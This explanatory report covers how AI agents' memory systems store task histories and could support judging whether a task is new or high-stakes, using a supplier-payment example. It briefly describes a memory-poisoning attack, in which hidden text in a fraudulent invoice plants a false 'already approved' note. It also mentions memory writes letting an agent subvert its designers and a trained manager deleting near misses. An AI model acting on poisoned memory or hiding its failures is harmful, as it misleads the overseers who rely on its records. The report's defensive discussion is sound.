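# How AI agents can use memory to judge whether a task is new or high-stakes

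## What novelty, stakes and memory mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, sees the results and continues until the task ends. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and handle payments, often with nobody checking each step. Some of these tasks need more care than others, and an agent could identify them by judging novelty and stakes. Novelty is how poorly the agent's stored experience covers the current task. Stakes are how much somebody could lose if the task goes wrong, including how hard the damage would be to undo. With usable estimates of both, an agent could do routine work quickly and keep slower methods, such as thinking longer or asking a person, for the tasks that need them. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a model chooses how to reason on the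 same two grounds. Researchers have mostly studied memory and the decision to ask for help separately, so much of the evidence comes from related problems.

An agent that pays a company's suppliers can face every combination of novelty and stakes. It can read the invoice inbox, look up purchase orders and send bank transfers. Paying a packaging firm's weekly invoice, which it has done 40 times, is familiar and low-stakes. If the invoice arrives one week with a different bank account on it, the task still looks familiar, but the stakes are high because fraudsters redirect payments this way. Summarising the month's payments in a format the agent hasn't used before is new but low-stakes. Making a first payment towards buying another company is new and high-stakes.

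### What an agent does and what it keeps

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task is finished or a person has to step in. In its example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. Besides the model, an agent has a harness (the instructions and limits it works under), tools, and an environment (the files and systems it can reach).

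This loop gives the model no lasting memory. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning that they carry no information from one call to the next. A call doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Within a session, the surrounding software makes up for this by sending the earlier conversation back to the model with every call, but that text is lost when the session ends. The payment agent would process its forty-first invoice with no record of the previous forty unless something outside the model had saved them and included them in its input.

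An AI agent's memory is usually an external store used alongside a model with frozen weights, and *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory this way. Long-term memory, in this sense, is information kept outside a single session that later sessions can read. Retrieval selects items from the store and shows them to the model for the current task. Some research designs instead change some of the model's parameters while it is in use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these designs and lists drift and instability among the risks.

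The task history is the most important part of that store here. It records past tasks with the actions taken, the results and any human corrections, and it is built from trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. Luo and colleagues write it as (o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T), where each o is something the agent observed and each a is what it did next, and they treat the raw store as the set of all such sequences. In one trajectory for the weekly invoice, the agent might receive an invoice for $2,000, look up the purchase order, see that the amounts match, send the transfer and get confirmation from the bank.

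An agent's record of past tasks is useful as evidence because it includes corrections. A trajectory that ends in a bank confirmation looks like a success even if an accountant called the next day to say that the agent had charged the wrong department. Forty trajectories stored without corrections like this would show that the agent had done the task often, but not that it had done it well.

### Four kinds of memory

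Designers usually divide an agent's memory into four kinds. Sumers and colleagues took this division from Soar, an earlier computer architecture for modelling intelligent behaviour, which had taken it from psychology. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Endel Tulving.

- Working memory holds what the agent needs for the decision in hand, such as the open invoice and the instruction to pay it by Friday.
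- Episodic memory holds past events: on 3 March the agent paid the packaging firm $2,000 and the bank confirmed it.
- Semantic memory holds facts, for instance that the firm allows 30 days for payment.
- Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as the checklist for matching an invoice to a purchase order. The code that sends a transfer belongs here, and so does whatever skill the model's weights contain.

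Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than writing to episodic or semantic memory, because a bad entry can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

The kinds of memory are less separate than the list suggests. In people, according to *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026), the systems interact and memories gradually change from one kind to another. For agents, *The Missing Knowledge Layer* contrasts a fact about a technique with the event of a user correcting the agent about it yesterday. The fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, while the event can fade unless it turns into a lasting habit. The payment agent has good reason to keep facts and events apart. "The firm's account number ends in 4471" is a fact, and the agent should be more concerned about the event "Somebody changed that number yesterday after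 an email."

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides memory into factual, experiential and working memory, and *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) counts earlier successes, failures and repair attempts as experiential memory. A task history is mostly episodic in the older scheme and experiential in the newer one. An agent judges novelty mainly from this history, but judging stakes depends more on facts, such as the terms of a contract or whether the bank can recall a transfer.

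### Measuring how alike two tasks are

To decide whether its history covers a task, an agent needs some measure of likeness. The common one starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, produced by a model whose training places texts with similar meaning close together. Cosine similarity then compares two such lists by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

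The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths means that only direction affects the result. A result of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no overlap and −1 means opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the weekly invoice has the embedding (3, 4, 0) and the version with the changed account has (4, 3, 0). Both have length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 5×5, gives a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. If the new summary is (0, 3, 4), its similarity to the weekly invoice is 12/25, or 0.48. An acquisition payment at (3, 0, 4) has a similarity to the weekly invoice of 9/25, or 0.36.

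*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) embeds each task's name, description and an example instruction, finds the three most similar tasks in an archive, and has a language model decide whether the new task is different enough to keep.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. The most dangerous of the four tasks has the score closest to 1 because nearly every word on the altered invoice matches the old one. *SAGE* (2026), a method for deciding which new facts to add to an agent's memory, reports that it has this weakness, since facts that differ in meaning can receive similar embeddings and paraphrases can receive dissimilar ones. Its tests used conversations and no tool-using tasks, but the weakness comes from the embeddings and should affect those tasks too. An exact comparison of the account number with the one on file would catch the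 change.

### Novelty is relative to a store of experience

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, call an observation novel when it is not close enough to anything in memory. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, give the idea a formula. Let D measure dissimilarity, let E be past experience, and let δ be a threshold. Then x is novel if

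min D(e, x) > δ, taken over every e in E.

A task counts as new when its distance D from even the nearest past case is greater than δ. Suppose the payment agent's store holds only the weekly invoice, D is one minus the cosine similarity, and δ is 0.3. The summary (0.52) and the acquisition payment (0.64) then count as new, and the changed account (0.04) counts as familiar.

For Boult and colleagues, E is everything the agent has experienced, recorded or not, but an agent can only consult the records it kept. If the company deletes last year's records, an old task will look new. Two agents with different pasts will also disagree about whether the same task is new. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) counts this against agent-relative definitions, because nobody can compare two agents on the "same" novelty unless their histories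 are identical. That objection is fair for a benchmark, but an agent deciding whether to continue with a task needs to know how prepared it is itself.

An agent's experience is also held in its model's weights, as well as in the store outside the model. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes implicit memory, the knowledge in the weights, from explicit memory in an external store, and a task can be new to only one of them. The payment agent may never have produced a summary in the new format, while its model saw thousands of similar tables in training. Conversely, a company's own approval code appears in no training text, but the agent has used it every week for a year. A score computed from the task history covers only explicit memory, so it will overstate how unprepared the agent is for the summary.

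A score can also go wrong on the altered invoice, which pairs a known supplier with an unknown account. Barto and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's distinction between absolute novelty, where some feature has never occurred before, and relative novelty, where familiar features occur in a new combination. The invoice is close to the relative kind. If the agent misses the change, Boult and colleagues would call it ignored novelty. They reserve "imperceptible" for changes that never reach the agent's observations, as when a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox but hasn't yet sent anything unusual.

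### Difficulty, ambiguity and uncertainty

A task can be hard without being new. Reconciling a month's accounts might take an accountant five hours, but an agent may have done it every month for three years. Difficulty is often measured by how long a task would take a person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, cites the evaluation group METR, which rates tasks this way.

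Ambiguity is a property of the request. The agent may have followed the instruction "Pay the packaging firm's invoice" many times, but the instruction has two readings if two invoices are open. The agent can look up some missing information, but as Anthropic observes, only the user can settle questions of preference or intent. More experience with invoices doesn't help much with those questions.

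Uncertainty is doubt about what is true or what will happen. Suppose an agent sends a transfer five minutes before the bank's daily cut-off, and its history shows that half of such transfers cleared the same day. The task is familiar, but the agent can't tell whether this transfer will clear the same day. An agent can also be confident but wrong about a task it has never done, which is worse.

Surprise differs from novelty because it requires a prediction that turns out to be wrong. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human decision-making, defines novelty by how rarely a state has occurred and surprise by how unexpected the state is given the previous state and action. A rejected transfer can surprise an agent that has seen several rejections before, if it expected the transfer to go through.

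The effect of novelty on performance also varies. Boult and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A near-optimal controller performed as well as before after reasonable changes to gravity, even though it still used the old value. It performed worse when a steady sideways force acted on the cart. CartPole is far simpler than a language model's work handling invoices, but the result is enough to show that a high novelty score doesn't necessarily mean an agent will fail.

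### Stakes and reversibility

Stakes depend on both the size of a possible loss and reversibility, meaning whether and how easily someone can undo an action's effects. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note to a customer, but little is lost if it was a mistake. A large transfer between two of the company's own accounts is easy to reverse despite its size. Reversibility can also change over time, since a bank may be able to recall a payment an hour after it leaves but not a week later.

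The probability of failure is separate from the stakes. Suppose the agent gets the weekly invoice wrong 2% of the time and each error costs $50 of staff time to fix. The expected loss is $1 per invoice. Suppose it would get a $5 million acquisition payment wrong only 0.1% of the time, but the money could not be recovered. The expected loss is $5,000. The acquisition payment is less likely to fail, but its stakes are 100,000 times higher because an error would lose $5 million rather than $50.

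Anthropic published an analysis in which its language model, Claude, scored the risk of 998,481 tool calls from customers' software, from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (substantial harm possible). These scores are closer to a measure of stakes than of probability. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. That is reassuring for single calls but less so for whole tasks, which Anthropic could not reconstruct from the sample. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task of 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the share for an agent that handles payments could be much higher.

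An agent also has to estimate the stakes before it acts. Boult and colleagues distinguish novelty from regret, which they define as the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action available. They can assign regret only after the fact, whereas the payment agent has to decide before it sends the money.

### What a sensible agent would do

If an agent considered only novelty, it would stop to ask about the harmless summary and pay the fraudster. Considering only stakes would work better on these four tasks, but the agent would have no reason to treat its first acquisition payment differently from its fiftieth.

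For an ordinary weekly invoice, the agent should check the amount against the purchase order and the account against its records, pay, and log the result. Asking a person for the forty-first time would waste their attention, and people who see too many approval requests start to approve them without checking.

Because the bank account has changed, the agent should hold the payment and escalate, even if the rest of the invoice looks ordinary. Escalating means handing the decision to a person or a stronger model before acting. Here it should go to a person, who can call the supplier on the number already on file. Replying to the invoice email would be useless, since the reply might go to the thief. Thinking longer would not help much either, because the agent's records don't show whether the supplier really changed its account.

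The agent should draft the summary and mention that it has not used the format before. A mistake would only mean writing a second draft. If the summary is going straight to a lender or a tax office, the task is just as new but the stakes are higher, so somebody should read it first.

The acquisition payment justifies both more thought and a human decision. The agent can read the contract, list the conditions the company must meet before paying, check the recipient's details against an independent source, and prepare the transfer. It should let someone with the authority to approve the payment send it, even if the model's training has given it good general knowledge of acquisitions.

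## How long-term memory systems store and recall experience

An agent can only compare a new task with what its memory kept of earlier ones. Designers mostly build memory systems to improve the agent's next answer, and the systems drop what doesn't help with that. The discarded material often includes the evidence the agent would need to judge whether a task is new or high-stakes.

To compare the main designs, suppose the packaging firm's forty-first invoice arrives on 9 June. It is for the usual $2,000, but it lists an account ending in 7720 instead of 4471. The agent matches the amount to the purchase order and prepares the transfer without checking the account. A rule in the company's payment software holds the transfer. An accountant phones the supplier, learns that it changed banks on 1 June, and releases the money. The accountant also tells the agent to have somebody phone before it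 pays into any changed account. The check takes 25 minutes, and the bank confirms the payment that afternoon.

The payment succeeded, but it was a near miss because the agent would have prepared the same transfer for a thief. A useful memory would record the near miss, the correction, the dates and the 25 minutes. It would also show that 40 earlier payments needed none of this.

### Writing, organising, retrieving and revising

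*AutoMem* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system into four modules: encode (write), store (organise), retrieve, and manage (revise).

- Writing selects what to take from a session. The system might save the whole trajectory of the 9 June payment, a two-line summary, or only the accountant's rule.
- Organising gives the saved material a form, such as text files, a list of embeddings or a graph of linked facts. The form limits what the agent can do later, since it can't follow links that nobody stored.
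- Retrieving picks items for the current task, usually by similar meaning, shared words or links.
- Revising changes the store over time by merging duplicates, settling contradictions and deleting old entries.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, write a similar scheme as four equations:

E = Extract(M)
Δ = Manage(H_old, E)
H_new = Materialize(H_old, Δ)
X = Retrieve(q, H_new)

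M is the new messages, and E is the records that the system extracts from them. Δ is the list of changes that turn the old store, H_old, into the new one, H_new. Given a query q, the system retrieves X, and the model receives only X. If extraction leaves the near miss out of E, no later step can restore it. Du and colleagues make the same point about failures in general, arguing that better retrieval can't repair a badly written record.

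Revising can erase how often something happened, even when the original record was good. Wu and colleagues list integrating (condensing repeated records into a summary) and filtering (removing redundant or obsolete ones) among their operations, and both carry this risk. With all 41 payments on record, the near-miss rate is one in 41, or about 2.4%. If the system merges the 40 routine payments into one entry and keeps the near miss as another, the rate appears to be 50%. If it absorbs the near miss into the routine entry, the rate appears to be zero.

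### Logs and files the agent searches itself

The simplest design saves the whole trajectory. Luo and colleagues call this the storage stage of agent memory, with one entry for each attempt. For the 9 June payment, the log would contain the prepared transfer, the hold, the accountant's instruction and the time of each step. It would not include anything that happened after the session closed, such as a complaint from the supplier a week later, unless other software added it.

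Raw logs record how often payments occur because each payment has its own entry, but they grow with every task. At 3,000 words per payment, 41 payments take up 123,000 words, which the agent has to search instead of reading in full. Luo and colleagues also cite findings that unlimited growth harms performance because errors in old entries carry over into new work.

An agent can instead keep its own notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files and commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete them. The tool adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to record progress in case the session is interrupted. In the example, the agent opens a file on the packaging firm and finds the account ending in 4471. Once the accountant has confirmed the change, the agent replaces it with the account ending in 7720 and adds a line about phoning first.

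The edited file no longer contains the old number, but the hosted version of this design keeps it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change permanently saves the earlier version. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that an audit log identifies the agent and session behind each memory, and reports that Netflix's agents carry forward corrections people make mid-conversation. These features are a good basis for a task history, but the files contain a near miss, a cost or a count only if the agent recorded it.

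A hosted store is also limited to 2,000 memories of up to 100 kB each. A company that pays 50 suppliers every week would reach that limit in 40 weeks if the agent wrote one file per payment, so the agent would have to group payments into larger files. Anthropic also suggests periodically clearing files that nobody has accessed for a long time. That is reasonable for coding preferences but risky for payments, because the company may buy another business only once in five years, and the notes from the last purchase would be the first files deleted.

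Files that an agent can edit are also open to attack. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions in untrusted text could lead an agent to write malicious content to them, which later sessions would trust. For example, hidden text in a fraudulent invoice could lead the agent to save the note "Finance has already approved this supplier's new account." The next payment would then look familiar and safe. Keeping approved account details in a read-only store would prevent this particular attack.

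### Paging between context and storage

*MemGPT* (2023) borrows virtual memory from operating systems. A computer with too little working memory moves data to disk and brings it back when a program needs it. MemGPT similarly moves text between external storage and the model's context window, the limited text the model can take in at once.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes three tiers of memory. The main context holds the instructions, recent messages and records in current use. Recall storage is a searchable database of all past messages, and archival storage holds documents and long-term knowledge, indexed by embedding. The model moves material between them by calling functions. For the June invoice, it might search the archive for the supplier's details, bring the account number into the main context, and then append the accountant's rule there. As newer tasks fill the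 window, the conversation about the hold leaves the main context but remains in recall storage.

MemGPT can keep all the evidence and still fail to use it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* uses the term "memory blindness" for an agent that doesn't know an important fact exists in storage. Moving the wrong record out of the context window produces no error message, only a slightly worse answer. Because a failed search can make a familiar task look new, the agent should record which searches it ran before concluding that it has no precedent. It also can't rely on a search that returns only the ten best matches to count past cases, since storage might hold records of 41 payments.

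### Extracted facts

*Mem0* (2025) stores short facts in place of long conversations. *Choosing How to Remember* (2026) describes its two stages, extraction and update. A language model first picks out facts from the new messages. It then chooses an operation for each one: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP, which leaves the store as it is. The June payment might produce these choices:

- "The firm's account ends in 7720" leads to UPDATE, replacing 4471.
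- "Somebody must phone before the agent pays into a changed account" leads to ADD.
- "The firm sends a $2,000 invoice every week" leads to NOOP, because the store already contains it.
- DELETE applies if an older entry allowed the agent to pay this supplier without checks.

NOOP is the right choice if the store only has to answer questions about the supplier, but it doesn't record how many payments were made, so the store may look the same after the second payment as after the forty-first. The store keeps the accountant's correction in the form of a rule, probably without the event that prompted it. It keeps the near miss only if the model treats it as a fact worth extracting, and it probably won't keep the 25 minutes.

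*Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Logan, 2026) describes a system that merges near-duplicate memories but keeps some record of repetition. When a new memory is similar enough to an old one, the system raises a reinforcement value on the old entry. Forty routine payments would leave one entry with a high value. Retrieving an entry also raises its value, so the value mixes how often the task occurred with how often the agent looked it up. Counting occurrences and retrievals separately would fix this.

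Logan's system also removes memories with low reinforcement and low salience when space runs short. It derives salience partly from sentiment, as an approximation of emotional intensity. Emotional intensity is a poor substitute for stakes, because a customer's angry message about a late thank-you card could score higher than a neutrally worded bank notice that a transfer is final.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LycheeMemory V2*, avoid overwriting altogether. Their system only appends records, and each has a type, the period it applies to, and links to the original dialogue. An entry for 7720 would join the entry for 4471 without replacing it. To save money, the system processes several exchanges together as a segment. It decides where a segment ends partly with a surprise score:

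s = 1 − max(sim(e, c), sim(e, h))

Here e is the embedding of the new exchange, c is the average embedding of the current segment, h is the embedding of the previous exchange, and sim is cosine similarity. If the accountant's message has a similarity of 0.40 to the segment and 0.55 to the previous exchange, s is 0.45. The system combines s with the loss of coherence and the length of the segment, and starts a new segment if the total is high enough.

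The formula resembles the nearest-case test for novelty, but it compares a message with the current conversation instead of the agent's whole history, so the accountant's call may be a change of subject without being new to the agent. The prepared transfer could also fall in one segment and the correction in the next. Giving both the same task identifier would keep them linked as one near miss.

### Linked notes and dated facts

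A-Mem stores experience as short notes, each with keywords and tags, following the Zettelkasten method of linked index cards. It then finds related notes by embedding similarity, according to *ThinkFlow* (2026). The June payment might become a note tagged "changed account" and "phone check". A-Mem could link it to the note on the previous invoice and to one about a different supplier that changed banks last year. The second link is valuable because the agent has little experience of this firm changing accounts but some of account changes in general.

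Logan describes how a new note in A-Mem also triggers updates to the attributes of earlier notes. After the near miss, the note for the fortieth invoice might gain the tag "confirm account by phone". This helps the agent next time, but it makes the history less accurate, because nobody doubted the account when the agent paid that invoice. Anyone counting past payments with a doubtful account would now get two instead of one. If the embedding includes the tags, the new tag could also make a later task appear closer to the fortieth payment. Wu and colleagues list A-Mem among the systems that archive the original messages, so a designer could calculate frequency from those and use the revised notes only for advice.

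Zep stores relations between people, organisations and things as a graph. A language model extracts triples, meaning a subject, a relation and an object, and Wu and colleagues explain that such graphs also record when a fact was created or became invalid. The June payment would produce something like this:

(packaging firm, receives payment at, account 4471), valid until 1 June
(packaging firm, receives payment at, account 7720), valid from 1 June

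The agent can then find the correct account for today and for an invoice it paid in May. It can also see that the new account is only eight days old, which is a good reason for caution. A plain fact store would have lost that detail. Judging past work fairly also requires recording when the agent learned of the change. If it had paid into 4471 on 4 June, the payment would have gone to the wrong account, but the agent would have had no reason to know.

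According to Wu and colleagues, Zep also archives the raw messages and can retrieve by words, embeddings or links. Matching words helps with account numbers, which embeddings handle badly. A near miss, such as an agent preparing a transfer before checking, is harder to fit into the graph. It is an event in a sequence, and the simple triples above have no place for what stopped the transfer or how long the check took. A designer could make the transfer itself an item in the graph and attach those details to it.

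### Memories of how to do a task

An agent needs more than facts about a supplier to know how to pay an invoice, so it can also retrieve records of earlier attempts, called trajectories. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) study a simple version of this, called ExpRAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*. ExpRAG computes an embedding e_i for each stored trajectory and an embedding φ(q) for the current situation. It then adds the K trajectories with the largest dot products φ(q) · e_i to the model's instructions. If every embedding has length 1, the dot product equals cosine similarity.

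ExpRAG keeps more of the needed evidence than most designs. It stores trajectories without filtering or merging them, and the index in the main experiments included both successes and failures. The prompt labels each trajectory as a success or failure when the outcome is known. The similarity of the best match could also be used directly in a novelty score. ExpRAG does not use such a score and returns the K closest trajectories however distant they are. An agent facing its first acquisition payment would receive trajectories from the most similar invoice payments and might follow them.

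The timing of the search also matters. Ferraz and colleagues compare retrieving once at the start with retrieving again during the task. An initial search for "pay the packaging firm's invoice" would bring up routine payments. Only a search after the agent has opened the invoice could find an earlier case of a changed account.

A success-or-failure label would still not show the near miss in June. Ferraz and colleagues tested their method on text simulations of household tasks and elementary science, which suit simple labels better than payments do. They mainly used trajectories from scripted experts. The memory bank was also fixed during use, so a payment agent would need a way to add its own new cases.

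*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes ReasoningBank as a database of task descriptions with a component that extracts lessons from each task. From the June payment it might extract "Confirm changed bank details through a contact already on file." That advice would also help with payroll and customer refunds, where a trajectory about packaging might never be retrieved. But the lesson alone doesn't show whether it rests on one near miss or 20 losses, or whether the sums were $2,000 or $2 million, so it would need links to the cases behind it.

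A skill goes further by turning experience into a procedure the agent can run. Du and colleagues give two examples: Voyager stores and validates reusable shortcuts, and Agent Workflow Memory stores and merges workflows. After the June incident, the company might have a payment skill that compares the account on the invoice with the one on file and stops if they differ. The check would run every time, whether or not the agent remembered the incident.

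Skills discard nearly all the history. Luo and colleagues describe this kind of abstraction as replacing a group of similar trajectories with a much smaller set of rules. The 123,000 words from 41 payments might become a 30-word procedure, but an agent can't use that procedure to work out how often payments failed. A skill can also make a new task look familiar. "Pay invoice" appears to cover an invoice in a foreign currency even if every payment so far has been in dollars. Storing the range of cases on which the skill has worked would help.

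### Latent memory and learned management

The memories above are all readable, but latent memory holds experience as vectors inside the model's processing. Xiong and colleagues distinguish it from both stored text and changes to the model's weights. MemGen and *ThinkFlow* both use it. Vectors can hold a lot in little space, and the distances between them might help show whether a task is new. But they are of limited use as a task history, because an accountant can't open the vector for 9 June to read the date, check the correction or remove a false entry. A company that used latent memory for speed would still need a readable log.

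Other researchers keep readable memories but train the model that manages them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. Memory-R1 uses this method to teach agents to manage and use memories, and Mem-alpha uses it to teach them to construct memories. *Memex(RL)* (2026) cites both. *Uni-Mem* (2026) also trains a memory manager for long tasks.

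The reward determines what such a manager keeps. If the manager is rewarded when the agent answers later questions correctly, training encourages it to store the new account number but gives it little incentive to store the 25-minute check. It might learn to delete near misses, since few questions would be about them. A designer who wanted estimates of novelty and stakes could reward the manager for predicting which payments would need correction, although it would have few examples of rare, costly errors to learn from.

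Automated search changes the design of the memory itself. AutoMem divides memory into four modules, with five options for writing, five for organising, six for retrieving and four for revising. This gives 600 combinations, minus the incompatible ones. A language model proposes a combination, and an agent tries it on a batch of tasks. The software sets aside failures unrelated to memory, such as timeouts, and attributes the rest to one of the four modules. It then writes a diagnosis, which the language model uses to propose the next combination.

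Xiong and colleagues' system, ALMA, searches more widely by having a model write each memory design as code. The model picks an earlier design from an archive, favouring those that have succeeded often but rarely been picked. It then reads the design's code and test logs, plans a change, and writes and tests the new version. In 11 rounds ALMA produced 43 designs, which the researchers tested in text-based simulations and puzzle games. They first let each design collect experience, then measured how often an agent using it succeeded at new tasks.

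AutoMem scores its candidates mainly on accuracy, and ALMA on success rate, so both count every mistake equally, however serious it is. In 1,000 payments, a wrong $5 million transfer would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, the same as a wrong $50 transfer. A search with that goal could easily select a memory system that drops the rare cases that matter most. The search methods don't require this goal, though. If someone labelled cases where the agent overlooked a relevant near miss, AutoMem could treat them as memory failures and trace each one to a module.

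### Consolidation between sessions

Consolidation rewrites stored memories between sessions, when the software can review many tasks at once. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched its version, called dreaming, on 6 May 2026. Dreaming was still a research preview in late 2026.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process in which a developer gives Claude an existing memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts. Claude reads both and writes a new store, in which it merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it found across the sessions. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. Claude does not change the original store, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one.

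Consolidation can reveal patterns that no single session shows. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) gives recurring mistakes as an example, including ones that several agents make. If the payment agent often prepared transfers before checking the recipient, a dream could identify the habit from several near misses, which would help in judging how likely the agent is to fail.

Dreaming could also erase the record of how often a task has occurred. Merging 41 payments would leave one entry, and keeping only the latest value would remove the earlier value, 4471. Developers can't rely on an instruction to repair this, since Anthropic notes that a request such as fixing the count in a particular section generally has no effect. They can ask the process to preserve certain content unchanged, or edit the new store directly afterwards. A separate program could also recalculate the counts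 from the transcripts, which remain until somebody deletes them. For payments, keeping the task history outside the store that dreaming rewrites would be safer.

OpenAI uses the same word for a feature of ChatGPT. The first version, in April 2025, gathered memories from past chats in the background, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version on 4 June 2026. The software revises memories as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore in July becomes a trip the user took in July 2026. In a payments agent's memory, the same process would change "the firm will change banks on 1 June" to "the firm changed banks on 1 June". This would keep the date but lose the earlier wording, which shows what the agent expected at the time, unless another log has it. ChatGPT's memory mainly personalises conversations, so it is evidence about consolidation in general more than about task histories.

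OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, turns earlier work into local files that include summaries and supporting evidence. The feature is off by default, and it skips sessions that are short-lived or still active. Skipping short sessions could lose the cases where an agent stopped early because something looked wrong.

OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), the notes that accompany the Codex source code, describes two phases. In the first, a model extracts a detailed memory and a short summary from each eligible session. In the second, a process selects among these and has an agent combine them into shared files. The selection excludes memories that have gone unused for longer than a set number of days and ranks the rest by how often Codex has used them, then by how recently.

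Usage count is a sensible guide to which records will help with everyday coding, but it doesn't measure how often a task occurred. A payment agent might consult one note about a changed bank account before every payment, giving the note a count of 40 for a single incident. The record of a $5 million acquisition payment might have a count of zero and be dropped from memory. If the agent used these counts to decide which records to keep, it would need an exemption for records of costly or irreversible work.

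### What a task record should hold

The fields below are the author's inference from what these designs keep and lose. They are not a published standard, and nobody has tested them as a set. The middle column shows how the 9 June payment might look.

| Field | Example | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier and original request | Payment 41: "Pay the packaging firm's invoice" | Novelty: comparison with later requests |
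| Exact details | Supplier, $2,000, account 7720, previous account 4471 | Both: finding changes that embeddings miss |
| Dates | Bank change on 1 June; agent learned of it on 9 June | Both: the age of facts and what the agent knew |
| Link to the full trajectory | Prepared transfer, hold, call, release | Both: checking the summary against events |
| Versions of the model, tools and permissions | The model and bank connection in use on 9 June | Novelty: whether past experience still applies |
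| Searches of memory before acting | Searched for the supplier, not for account changes | Novelty: telling a failed search from a new task |
| Estimates before acting | "Familiar task; 1% chance of error" | Both: comparing predictions with results |
| Outcome and who confirmed it | Paid; confirmed by the bank and the accountant | Novelty: whether the agent has done such work well |
| Failures and near misses | Account not checked; payment rule held the transfer | Both: how the agent fails and what stops the harm |
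| Human corrections, word for word | "Have somebody phone before you pay into a changed account" | Both: where the agent's judgement fell short |
| Actual cost and possible loss | 25 minutes of staff time; $2,000 at risk | Stakes: size of the loss |
| Reversibility | Whether the bank can recall the transfer, until when, and at what cost | Stakes: how hard the damage is to undo |

The records have no frequency field because the agent should calculate frequency by counting them. That only works if every attempt has its own record, including attempts the agent abandoned or handed to a person. Which records it counts should also depend on the question. The June payment is the agent's forty-first to this supplier, but perhaps only its second into a recently changed account.

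The system should add later information to these records without overwriting them. If the supplier reports in July that the money never arrived, the record should contain both the original confirmation and the complaint. An outcome that nobody has checked should remain "unknown", because counting it as a success would make the agent's history look better than it was.

Agents can still use summaries, linked notes and skills for most everyday tasks, provided that each one points back to the records behind it. The agent would read the 30-word payment procedure for an ordinary invoice and open the full record when the account number didn't match. At 5 kB per record, excluding the trajectories, 100,000 payments would take up about 500 MB, so storage would not be a serious obstacle. Getting people to fill in the outcomes and corrections would probably be harder.

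## How well these memory systems work

Most tests of agent memory check whether a system can answer questions about old conversations. Few come close to checking whether an agent can recognise a new or high-stakes task. The results are still useful, because an agent that can't find its records, or finds outdated ones, will misjudge both how new a task is and how much is at stake.

### Questions about old conversations

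*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) counts LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM among the benchmarks the industry treats as standard. LoCoMo uses long computer-generated dialogues, from which researchers later drew questions and answers. LongMemEval uses chat histories of adjustable length. Some of its questions concern facts that later changed, and for others the correct response is that the history doesn't contain the answer. BEAM uses generated dialogues of about a million tokens (words or parts of words).

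Suppose a user says in January that they go running on Tuesdays, and in March that they have switched to Thursdays. A question in the style of LongMemEval might be "Which day do I go running?" The correct answer is Thursday, and a system that retrieves only the January conversation will get it wrong.

He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, ran 11 memory systems on a version of the benchmark called LongMemEval-S. They compared them with plain retrieval, which cuts the raw history into chunks and shows the model the ones closest to the question. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answering, the scores included these:

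| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the history | 17.6% |
| Results from OpenViking | 63.0% |
| Results from MAGMA | 76.0% |
| Results from Memory-R2 | 79.0% |
| One plain search of the history | 82.0% |
| Results from A-Mem | 84.0% |
| The entire history | 84.0% |
| Two plain searches of the history | 90.0% |
| Only the relevant passages | 92.8% |

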